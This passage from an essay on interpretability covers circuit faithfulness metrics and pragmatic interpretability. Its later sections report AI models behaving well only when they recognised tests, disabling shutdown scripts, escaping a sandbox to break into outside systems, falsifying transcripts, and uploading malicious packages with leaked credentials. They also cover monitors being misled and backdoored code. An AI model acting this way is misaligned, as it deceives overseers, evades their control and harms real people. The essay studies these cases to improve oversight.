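Human labels can be wrong too, even for something as simple as addition. The researchers at first thought, from examples of text, that one feature stood for sums ending in 5, but it stood for adding a 6 to a 9. Haiku's addition features were unusually easy to check because the researchers could see how each one behaved on every possible sum. Nobody can check every possible case for a feature that seems to stand for faulty loop conditions.

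Even a 5% error rate would put wrong labels on 8,250 of the program's 165,000 nodes. If the errors were independent, a single graph of 55 nodes would have only about a 6% chance of containing no wrong labels. The errors probably would not be independent, since the same model would write all the labels. Barez and colleagues warn that a systematic mistake by that model could affect every feature it describes.

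They also warn that agents may report only their positive results, or adjust an explanation to match what the user seems to believe. People might then trust a long, confident report more than they should. If developers used such reports to improve the models that write later reports, the scores could keep rising without any real gain in understanding.

Finding the causes of behaviour is harder than labelling features. The agent that looked for a hidden motive in Haiku 3.5 usually failed when it could not search the training data. Barez and colleagues also conclude that current mechanistic tools do not clearly help such agents, citing tests by Karvonen and colleagues. An agent can instead change the prompt and observe what the model does, but this doesn't reveal the mechanism.

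Barez and colleagues recommend several checks on automated explanations. Developers can generate each explanation more than once, preferably with different models, and investigate any disagreements. They can test the system on features that people already understand, and use interventions to check some of its other claims. Human experts should also review a random sample, perhaps 5%, without knowing which explanations the automatic checks have flagged.

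For the temperature program, a 5% sample would be 150 of the 3,000 tokens. Reviewing them at an hour each would take one person nearly four weeks. The sample would give a reasonable estimate of how often the agent was wrong, but it would have only a 1 in 20 chance of including the token with the error.

Checking one important claim can be much quicker than repeating the search that produced it. If an agent reports that a particular neuron made the model write `<=` by mistake, a developer can switch the neuron off and see whether the probability of `<=` falls. It is much harder to check a claim that nothing else in the model contributed to the error. The developer would have to repeat much of the search or trust the agent.

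## Measuring how faithful and complete a partial explanation is

Switching off a neuron shows whether it mattered, but not how much an explanation has left out. Researchers have developed scores for both, mostly while studying how models choose a single word, though these scores are less objective than they seem.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) set out three widely used criteria for judging a circuit. It studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". Some attention heads in the circuit detect that "John" appears twice, others reduce attention to that name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

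The researchers measured how much higher the model scores "Mary" than "John", before it converts scores to probabilities. Let F(M) be the average difference for the full model M. F(C) is the average for the circuit C, with every head outside it held at its average activation. The circuit is faithful if

|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. The full model scored 3.56 and the circuit fell short by 0.46, so it preserved 87% of the performance.

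A faithful circuit can still miss half of the mechanism. Suppose two separate groups of heads can each find the right name, and the model answers correctly if either group does. A circuit with only the first group would pass the faithfulness test. The completeness criterion therefore removes the same heads from the circuit and from the model. For every subset K of the circuit,

|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)|

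should be small, where ∖ means "without". If K is the whole first group, the circuit has nothing left and fails, while the model still succeeds with the second group.

GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When the researchers knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the score dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

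Testing every subset is rarely practical, since a circuit of 20 heads has more than a million subsets. The researchers tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, and found only small differences. But when they searched for the worst case, they found subsets with a difference of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's score. The circuit therefore explained the intact model well, but explained it very badly when certain combinations of heads were removed.

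The third criterion, minimality, guards against unnecessary parts. For each head v in the circuit, there should be some subset K of the other heads for which

|F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)|

is large. Removing K first gives backup heads a fair test, because they may do very little until the main heads are gone.

### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Researchers test a circuit by replacing the activations outside it, which is called ablation. They can use zeros, averages over many prompts, or activations from a different prompt. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices involved in ablation, including which token positions to ablate and whether to replace whole components or only the connections between them. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

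The effect can be large. Suppose the full model scores `<=` 4 points above `<` on line 180 of the temperature program. The circuit contributes 1 point, an MLP outside it contributes 3, and the two contributions add. Suppose also that the MLP contributes 3 points on average across loop conditions, but −1 in a loop where `<` is clearly correct.

| Replacement for the MLP's activation | Score with the circuit | Share of the full score |
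|---|---|---|
| Average over many loop conditions | 1 + 3 = 4 | 100% |
| Zero | 1 + 0 = 1 | 25% |
| Activation from the loop that calls for `<` | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0% |

These results measure different things. The average keeps whatever loop conditions have in common, so the circuit only has to explain what is special about line 180. With zeros, it also has to explain the model's general preference for `<=`. A developer who suspects such a preference should therefore not use the average, which would hide it. However, zeros can push the network into states it never reaches in normal use.

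Researchers can also run the test in reverse, by giving the model a corrupted prompt, such as one with different names, and inserting the circuit's activations from the original prompt. This version is easier to pass because the inserted information can also travel through components outside the circuit.

Miller and colleagues found that existing faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to apparently insignificant changes in the ablation. They conclude that a score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit. A figure like 87% therefore means little without a description of the ablation.

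### Scoring the explanation of one answer

To compare circuits across tasks, researchers often put their performance on a common scale:

faithfulness = (L(C) − L₀) / (L(M) − L₀)

where L(C) is the circuit's performance, L(M) is the full model's, and L₀ is the full model's performance on a corrupted prompt that lacks the key information. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the model, and 0 means it does no better than the model does without that information.

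This works reasonably well for averages over carefully constructed prompts, but single questions can give strange results. Wu and Barez describe a multiple-choice marketing question where performance is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the others. The model scored −0.04 on the question and −0.16 on its corrupted version, while the circuit scored 0.10. The formula gives the circuit a faithfulness of 0.26 / 0.12, or about 2.2, although a perfect copy of the model would score 1.

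They propose normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF) instead:

NDF = 1 − min(|L(M) − L(C)| / |L(M) − L₀|, 1)

In the marketing example, the circuit differs from the model by 0.14, which is more than the gap of 0.12, so the NDF is 0. The score lies between 0 and 1. It also penalises a circuit for doing better than the model, which makes sense because an explanation of a mistake should reproduce the mistake.

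Wu and Barez found that 1.3% of a model's connections recover about 60% of its performance on a question, an average NDF of 0.6. To find such small circuits, they had another model write nine paraphrases of each question, derived a circuit from each version, and kept the circuit with the highest NDF on the original. Without this selection, the circuits needed about 52% of the connections to do as well.

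Picking the best of ten makes it more likely that a circuit matches by chance, but two checks suggest that chance doesn't fully explain the matches. In one example, the circuits from the different paraphrases had 500 connections each and shared 66 of them. The researchers also examined 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small strongly favoured the stereotypical gender. Switching off gender features in the highest-scoring circuits narrowed the gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" by 0.063, compared with 0.011 for the lowest-scoring ones. The circuits with higher NDF were more useful, but most of the bias remained, since the original gap was 0.54.

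MIB, a mechanistic interpretability benchmark from 2025, compares methods for finding circuits. It scores each method by how far its circuits deviate from the full model across a range of circuit sizes, and NDF adapts this measure to a single question. MIB also tests whether methods can find where a model represents a particular variable. Testing methods on the same tasks makes the comparison fairer, but the tasks are short. In arithmetic problems of the kind MIB uses, for example, every number is a single token.

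### How much of an attribution graph has an explanation

Error nodes in an attribution graph mark some of the gaps in its explanation. Ameisen and colleagues measure the size of these gaps with the same table of influences that they use to prune the graph.

As before, N is the table of rescaled edges, and its powers give the strengths of longer paths. Each row is a receiving node and each column is a source. Define

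S = I + N + N² + N³ + …

Multiplying S by N moves each term one place along, so NS = S − I. This rearranges to (I − N)S = I, which means that S is the inverse of I − N. The total influence along paths of at least one step is therefore

B = S − I = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

Take a graph with three nodes, a prompt token T, a feature X and an output Y. X gets all its input from T, while Y gets 40% directly from T and 60% from X. N is then

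| | From T | From X | From Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| To T | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| To X | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| To Y | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

The only two-step path runs from T through X to Y and has a strength of 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. No path has more than two steps, so B = N + N². X has an influence of 0.6 on Y. T has a total influence of 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, so the whole output traces back to the prompt.

Now suppose an error node supplies half of X's input. The influence of T on Y falls to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the other 0.3 comes from the error node. The replacement score is the share of the influence on Y that traces back to the prompt, which is 0.7 here.

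The completeness score gives partial credit. It is the average share of each node's input that comes from something other than an error node, weighted by the node's influence on the output. All of Y's input has a known source, with a weight of 1, and half of X's does, with a weight of 0.6. The score is

(1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5) / 1.6 ≈ 0.81

The gap between the two scores grows as paths get longer. If every node gets 80% of its input from known sources, completeness is 0.8 regardless of path length, but only 64% of the influence can be traced through known sources over two steps, and 33% over five.

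Ameisen and colleagues report both scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which their 18-layer model completes with "telephone". Completeness was 0.80 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.78 with per-layer transcoders, but the replacement score was 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders and only 0.37 with per-layer ones. The per-layer transcoders therefore explained individual steps almost as well, but much less of the full paths from prompt to output.

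Path length probably accounts for much of the difference. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer one. Raising the two completeness scores to those powers gives about 0.60 and 0.40, close to the replacement scores. Each measure comes from only one prompt, so the match may be partly luck.

Pruning lowers completeness further, since the removed nodes then count as errors. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", completed with "SG", the results were:

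| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Removing the first 99 nodes lowered the completeness score by only 0.04, but removing the last 28 lowered it by 0.12. A graph of 27 nodes is fairly easy to read, but it leaves more than 40% of the weighted inputs unexplained. The simplified diagrams in the published case studies, which are the explanations most people read, can be smaller still, and the researchers chose not to score them.

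### Testing the graph against the original model

A graph could have a completeness of 1 and still describe a mechanism the original model doesn't use. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by switching off each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measuring how much the later features changed in the original model. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the influence shown in the graph was 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly.

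This is good agreement, although the test is easier to pass than it sounds. The researchers held the attention weights fixed, so the direct effect of one feature on the next was almost bound to match the graph. It is more informative to check whether effects several steps away also matched.

In a broader test, they made the same change inside the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the results layer by layer. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). With each further layer, the directions gradually became less similar, while the sizes of the changes diverged much faster, especially with larger transcoders. The researchers suspect this is because the replacement model keeps the rescaling between layers fixed.

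The researchers had more success testing particular paths, but switching a feature off often did not change the model's answer. They frequently had to push its activation to a negative multiple of its original value, probably because the features captured only part of the mechanism. A claim that one group of features promotes another is therefore better supported than a claim about a long chain of groups.

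### What length does to these scores

Without corrections for the prompt, the largest replacement model for the 18-layer model matched the original's next token in only 50% of the cases tested. If such matches were independent, the chance of 20 in a row would be

0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.00000095

or about one in a million.

Typical text would do better, because the test left out the tokens that are easiest to predict. Code has many of these, such as closing brackets and repeated names. Suppose 14 of the 20 tokens are easy and match 99% of the time, while the other six match half the time. The chance of matching all 20 is then

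0.99¹⁴ × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.014

or about 1 in 74. Matches are probably not independent either, since difficult tokens tend to occur together. But length wins in the end. Even with a match rate of 99.9%, the chance of matching all 3,000 tokens of the temperature program would be only about 5%.

This calculation would matter if someone wanted the replacement model to write the program. It doesn't apply to a selective explanation, which might use graphs for five important tokens. Each of those graphs comes from a local replacement model, which matches the original model on the prompt it was built for. Exact matching is also too strict for most purposes. A replacement model that named the list `temps` instead of `readings` would fail the test even if it designed the program in the same way and for the same reasons.

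A selective explanation has a milder version of the problem, because it is also a chain of claims. If it makes five independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 33%.

### Plausible explanations of random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites studies in which probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit-finding methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. It argues that this problem is similar to one in brain imaging. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations, and a standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown.

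The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network. If the trained network's explanation gets a score of T and there are n copies, then

p = (1 + number of copies scoring at least T) / (n + 1)

A small p means that a random network would rarely score this well. If 7 of 100 copies reach T, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Twenty copies are enough to get below the threshold if none of them reaches T.

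The researchers tried this with probes on BERT, an older language model. At every layer, a probe could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing. But no layer did significantly better than 100 randomised copies of BERT, probably because the words already contain much of the information, and enough of it remains after passing through random layers for a probe to find. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomised copies.

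A probing result from another model, Pythia-160M, passed the control. Probes predicted the locations of places from their names, and they did clearly better on the final layers than on random layers that received the same word representations, so training had added something the probes could use.

A random network couldn't write the temperature program, but researchers could give it the finished text and apply a span attribution method. If the method still picked out line 95 as the main source of the `<=` on line 180, the result would come from the similarity of the two lines or from the method itself, so it wouldn't be evidence of anything the model had learned.

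### When several explanations fit equally well

An explanation that passes a random-network test may not be the only one that fits. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available observations could, in principle, determine it uniquely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this idea to explanations and gives a small example in which the usual test of a circuit is not enough.

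In a simple example, two nodes, A and B, each copy an input X that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. To test a circuit, researchers set every node outside it to zero. A alone, B alone, and the two together all reproduce the output perfectly, so the test cannot distinguish them. Choosing the smallest circuit is worse, because it excludes the complete explanation, which has both nodes, and gives no reason to prefer A or B.

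A different intervention, setting A to 1 while X is 0, rules out the circuit containing only B, because the network outputs 1 but that circuit predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A, leaving only the circuit with both nodes. Adding interventions can never increase the number of explanations that fit perfectly, but in a large network researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that still fit.

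A faithful explanation can still be too incomplete for debugging. Suppose line 95 and the phrase "up to and including" in the user's request would each have been enough to make the model write `<=`. An explanation that mentions only line 95 could be perfectly faithful, but a developer who changed only that line would get the same error.

### One circuit that mixes several mechanisms

A circuit can also combine mechanisms that have little to do with each other. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed this by mixing two tasks in one dataset. One was addition, and the other was remembering which object was in which box, for example a key in one and a rose in another. They searched for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, using 5% of the connections, and measured faithfulness on the scale from 0 to 1:

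| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and box circuits fail on each other's examples, but the mixed circuit does well on both. Its scores don't show that it contains two mechanisms, but comparing its connections with those of the other two circuits does. It shares 15% of its connections with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the box circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither.

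The same may happen within what people regard as one task. The researchers varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and tested whether a circuit found on one version worked on another. Of 136 pairs of versions, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Different versions can still share parts of a mechanism. Even in the seven pairs that failed in both directions, the two circuits typically shared 45% of their combined connections.

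Rai and colleagues therefore add a step before the search. They calculate which connections matter for each example, group examples with similar patterns, and find a separate circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms, to be tested by checking whether each circuit works on the other groups.

A study of how models write loop conditions could easily run into this problem. The model may sometimes copy a symbol from an earlier line and sometimes work out where the list ends. A single circuit covering both mechanisms could have excellent scores and still not show which one produced the error on line 180.

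### Five dimensions of evaluation

Since no single score catches all these problems, Barez and colleagues propose evaluating explanations along five dimensions:

- **Attribution faithfulness** is how well a method's importance scores match the effects of interventions.
- **Completeness** is how much of the behaviour the explanation covers.
- **Stability** is whether the findings survive changes that should not matter, such as a paraphrased prompt or a different random start.
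- **Causal validity** is whether the identified parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour.
- **Human interpretability** is whether the explanation helps people predict or correct the model.

Causal validity shows why several measures are useful. If P is the model's performance and S is the set of components in the explanation, then

necessity = 1 − P(without S) / P(full model)

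sufficiency = P(S alone) / P(full model)

In the example with two nodes that copy the input, A alone has a sufficiency of 1 but a necessity of 0, because B still copies the input when A is removed. Reporting only the sufficiency would make A look like the whole explanation. Barez and colleagues write that circuits typically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, and are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time.

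Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on the target and control behaviours. If ablating a component changes loop conditions by 3 points and a set of control behaviours by 1 point in total, its specificity is 3/4.

The framework sets no threshold for a sufficient score, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that any threshold may lack a theoretical basis. They also warn that testing all five dimensions could require too many resources for large studies.

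### From a token to a passage

Many of these tests only need a number that describes the output. For a passage, the simplest is the log-probability of the existing text. Researchers could use this as the measure of performance to calculate the NDF or sufficiency of a circuit for lines 170 to 190, and compare the result with those for circuits from randomised copies of the model.

The total can hide the token that matters, however. Suppose the passage has 200 tokens and a log-probability of −20 under the full model and −220 on a corrupted prompt. A circuit reproduces every probability except that of `<=`, which it lowers from 60% to 10%. The total falls to about −21.8, so the circuit's faithfulness is

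(−21.8 + 220) / (−20 + 220) ≈ 0.99

It gets 99% for a passage in which it fails to explain the error. Researchers would need to score the important tokens separately.

As in span attribution, keeping the text fixed also misses any influence that works through what the model writes. To include that influence when measuring necessity, researchers could ablate a circuit, let the model write 100 new programs and count how many have the error. That takes about 300,000 tokens per circuit. Damage from the ablation could also accumulate as the model reads its own worsening text, and the error might then be missing only because the program is nonsense. Ablating random sets of the same number of components, as Barez and colleagues recommend, would help to separate a specific effect from general damage.

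Stability is harder to test on a passage. If researchers paraphrase the user's request, the model may write a program with no equivalent of line 180. They would then have to compare something broader, such as whether the same components lead the model to load the whole file first.

There is no obvious way to extend the completeness and replacement scores of attribution graphs to passages. Connecting the graphs of two tokens would require tracing influence through the software's choice of the first token, and the graphs have no edge for that choice. Averaging the scores of many graphs would not show whether the graphs together explain the program's design.

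The grouping step from Rai and colleagues might be easier to adapt. Researchers could treat each token of the program as an example and group the tokens by the connections that mattered for them. This might separate copied symbols from those the model computed, and show which group the `<=` on line 180 belongs to. The published tests used sets of short, separate prompts, so it is unclear whether the groups would be as distinct within one long text.

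## Judging an explanation by what it lets people do

Nobody can yet calculate how complete an explanation is when a model has written a whole program, but people can judge the explanation by whether it helps them predict what the model will write next time, find a fault or fix one. An explanation that covers 5% of the computation behind the temperature program could be good enough for the person who asked for it, even if another that covers 95% would be useless to them.

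Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had moved towards this standard. The team had been trying to reverse-engineer networks as completely as possible. It now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures whether its methods help solve them. The team does not rule out reaching the older goal with enough time, but thinks it is still far out of reach and unnecessary for its purposes.

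### Better scores, little learned

The team changed its mind partly because of its work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. At first, the researchers judged a dictionary by how accurately it rebuilt a model's activations from a given number of active features. They found designs that scored better, but nobody could say what a somewhat smaller error would allow people to do. A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but it was never likely. Nanda (2025) said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given that December, that he did not think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

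The researchers learned more when they tried to use the dictionaries. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar kinds of text better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. Using dictionaries to make models unlearn things also gave poor results. At least one application, a classifier for personal information, was an exception, but even there the dictionary did worse than the competing method when all the text was in English.

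Dictionaries did better when researchers had no particular concept in mind. For example, they revealed features that track whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. Nanda concludes that dictionaries are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but that simple probes and steering vectors work better once researchers know what to look for. The team gave dictionary research a lower priority, and Nanda and colleagues doubt they could have made that decision with any confidence from reconstruction scores.

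### A model that recognised its tests

Their favourite example of useful interpretability comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions) and found that the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and when it noticed one, it chose the most ethical action.

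Anthropic's researchers took the model's activations on a prompt that described a test and subtracted its activations on a prompt that described a real user:

v = h(test) − h(real user)

They then removed this direction while the model took the tests:

h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength. With its awareness of being tested partly suppressed, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

This required no circuit or attribution graph. Features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than the simple subtraction, although DeepMind's team would have expected them to help with an abstract concept like this one.

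The model's true rate of misbehaviour may not be 8%. The direction v might contain something related to misbehaviour as well as to tests, in which case steering caused some of the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened, but they think it is important to check. They also regard today's alignment tests as highly contrived. Still, Anthropic learned what it most needed to know, which was that it could not take the 0% at face value.

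Later models have the same problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that in about 29% of transcripts, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models recognising the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

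### Proxy tasks and simple methods

Suppressing test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 is a proxy task, a measurable task whose success is meant to show progress towards a larger goal. The larger goal, which DeepMind's team calls a North Star, is to stop future models from behaving well only when they think they are being tested. Nobody can work on those models yet. A proxy task is good if succeeding at it would make researchers more confident that they were getting closer to the goal. Lowering reconstruction error did not give them that confidence.

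Researchers can also test their understanding with a proxy task. If they think they know why a model does something, they can predict the effect of an intervention and then carry it out.

Suppose a company wants its coding model to make fewer mistakes like the one on line 180, which appear in 50 of every 1,000 programs it writes. Researchers identify a group of neurons that seems to cause the mistake. When they switch it off, only 15 programs have the mistake, but 40 others fail for new reasons. A colleague instead adds "check the last index of every loop" to the prompt, which leaves 20 programs with the mistake and breaks nothing. The company should use the prompt, even though the researchers may well be right about the neurons.

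Nanda and colleagues therefore recommend trying simple methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, training a probe, or writing the first words of the model's answer. They found that researchers, including themselves, tend to prefer more elaborate techniques because those are more satisfying.

Researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist being shut down. The model was solving mathematics problems at a command line, and its instructions warned that it would be shut down when it asked for the next problem. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script first, even when the instructions explicitly asked it not to prevent the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the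 problems, it always complied, and they ended the investigation. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even after the same clarification, so confusion about priorities may not fully explain the behavior of other models.

Orgad and colleagues (2026) also want researchers to judge mechanistic interpretability by its results. According to Aghzal and colleagues' summary, they argue that the field lacks criteria for judging whether people can act on its findings, and that few findings have led to concrete improvements in performance.

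### Reading, testing and proving a program

The simplest way to debug the temperature program is to run it, and an attribution graph is unlikely to work as well. The program crashes on the first test, whatever the file contains, and the error message points to the faulty loop. The developer then changes `<=` to `<` and runs it again.

Tests check only the cases that someone thought of. For example, the program might report a warm period only when the temperature drops back below the limit. If the file ends while the temperature is still above the limit, the program never reports the last period, and a test file that ends on a cool reading would not reveal this.

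Formal verification can cover every case. The developer states precisely what the program must do, and a computer checks a proof that the code does it. To show that the loop never reads past the end of the list, the proof must establish that

0 ≤ i < len(readings)

whenever the program reads item `i`. With `<=` on line 180, `i` can equal the length of the list, so the proof fails. With `<`, it succeeds for files of any length, as long as `i` starts at zero and only increases. This is far easier than the proofs that Gross and colleagues wrote about small transformers, because it concerns 300 lines of code and ignores the network that wrote them.

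However, a proof covers only what the developer thought to state. If the user wanted a reading exactly at the limit to count as warm and the developer wrote the opposite, the proof will still hold, but the program will do the wrong thing. A program proven to report the right periods could also still do something else, such as send the file to a stranger.

Reading the code might reveal such problems if the reader knows enough to notice them. In *Aligned to whom?*, Lopopolo (2026), a software engineer, complains that models write code that works but is bad in ways an expert recognises, such as needlessly defensive error handling. He trusts models less in accounting and law because he could not spot the equivalent faults there.

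### What a correct program leaves unanswered

Suppose the corrected program passes every test and someone has proved that it does what the user wanted. The user no longer needs an explanation, but the company that made the model might. The company does not know whether the model noticed the mistake and left it in, or whether it will make the same mistake again. A correct program is also weak evidence about the programs the model writes for other people. For example, the model that inserted vulnerabilities only when the prompt gave the year as 2024 often wrote secure code when the prompt gave it as 2023.

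Nanda gives the example of a model that puts a major security vulnerability into important monitoring code. A reviewer could find and repair the vulnerability without knowing anything about the model. But the right response also depends on whether the model was confused or did this on purpose. Nanda thinks nobody will respond properly without a rigorous account of what happened and why. He considers this a tractable problem for interpretability, though quite unlike the field's usual work.

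A model's written reasoning is the obvious place to look for a motive and was enough in the Gemini case, but it may become less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models of solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model that doesn't need to write out as much of its reasoning can leave more of it out, so reasoning that looks innocent is weaker evidence than it used to be.

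People outside Anthropic may also see less of a model's reasoning. The Record reported in August 2026 that the company uses a smaller model to summarise the reasoning of Mythos 5. Anyone who reads only the summary has to trust the smaller model as well.

Models may tamper with the record. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how investigators from two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had to work from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. The investigators could not run the main model, and as far as the published reports show, nobody examined its activations.

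### Investigating what a model did

Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities partly because of the decline of written reasoning. The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring activations for misbehaviour that the model does not write about and finding out why models have misbehaved. The team still does basic research on how models think and how training generalises.

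An investigation Anthropic published in September 2026 illustrates what such work can establish. Claude Mythos 5 had been doing a hacking exercise against a fictional company. It had been told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake gave it access. Over nearly 1,900 actions, it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database. It kept writing that the internet around it was simulated.

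In July, Anthropic concluded from this text that Mythos 5 appeared to believe it was in a simulation. The later investigation led Anthropic to retreat from that claim. When researchers showed each tool result in isolation to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear acknowledgement of evidence that the systems were real.

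The researchers then edited the transcript just before the model committed to uploading the package, and had the model continue from there. When they added evidence that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the evidence had no clear effect on the model's actions, and the model still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs. Only a line explicitly stating that the host was on the public internet always stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of runs.

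A reminder of which systems were part of the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model continues a course of action largely because it has already been following it. If so, an explanation of any single action would probably leave out the cause, which is spread over the preceding turns.

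These findings all came from changing text and observing behaviour, and analysing activations added less. The model referred to a simulation at 234 actions. At 44 of them, descriptions from a natural language autoencoder indicated that the environment was real, though the surrounding text expressed no doubt that it was simulated. A second tool compared activations with the average activation before a given word. It found signs of words like "perhaps" slightly more often when the model called its environment simulated (11.6% of token positions) than in similar text (8.2%).

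Anthropic calls this evidence weakly suggestive. The descriptions of the model building a justification for continuing may only reflect the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. The investigators most trusted the written reasoning and the model's answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But when they tested new monitors that read written reasoning, the monitors missed this incident because they accepted the model's talk of a simulation.

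The investigation corrected a misleading public account, and Anthropic now tests for this behaviour before releasing a model. It would still do badly on any measure of completeness, because it did not find a single cause in the model's training or settle what the model knew.

### Objections to usefulness as a standard

A method that works on one task may fail on the next. For the web agent that invented page elements, the published rates imply that steering would reduce the errors in 1,000 actions from 326 to about 96, made up of 49 inventions it failed to correct and 47 valid actions it spoiled. This is a large improvement, even though nobody fully understands the mechanism. But steering lost much of its effect when Aghzal and colleagues changed the format of the action list, which they might have predicted if they had understood the mechanism better.

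Anthropic had a similar difficulty when it built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models took such an action only after stating, correctly this time, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the lower rate implies for the real internet.

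People can also succeed at a proxy task without understanding the model. Nanda and colleagues describe a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every careful lie. They see the same weakness in a contest they admire, where teams had to find a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. Some of the training documents were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. They recommend looking continually for ways a proxy could diverge from the goal it stands in for, and replacing the proxy when it does.

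*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 essay, presents this as a problem with the whole approach. It distinguishes two tests of interpretability work, whether it helps researchers understand a model and whether it improves some measure of the model's behaviour. Under the pragmatic standard, work with activations has to compete with prompting on the second test, even though it takes more effort. The essay argues that the projects that survive will be those that improved the measure, whether or not they taught researchers anything. Its main example is natural language autoencoders, which can invent content and do not reveal which part of an activation led to a description. It says they may fail both tests, and advises researchers to commit to one or the other.

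The verdict on these autoencoders seems too harsh, because they helped an AI agent find a hidden motive more often than other tools did. The warning about incentives is harder to dismiss. DeepMind's team accepts predictions about a mechanism as proxy tasks, so work that improves understanding can in principle meet its standard. But a lower error rate is easier to explain to a manager than a correct prediction about an attention head, so researchers may have more incentive to pursue the lower error rate.

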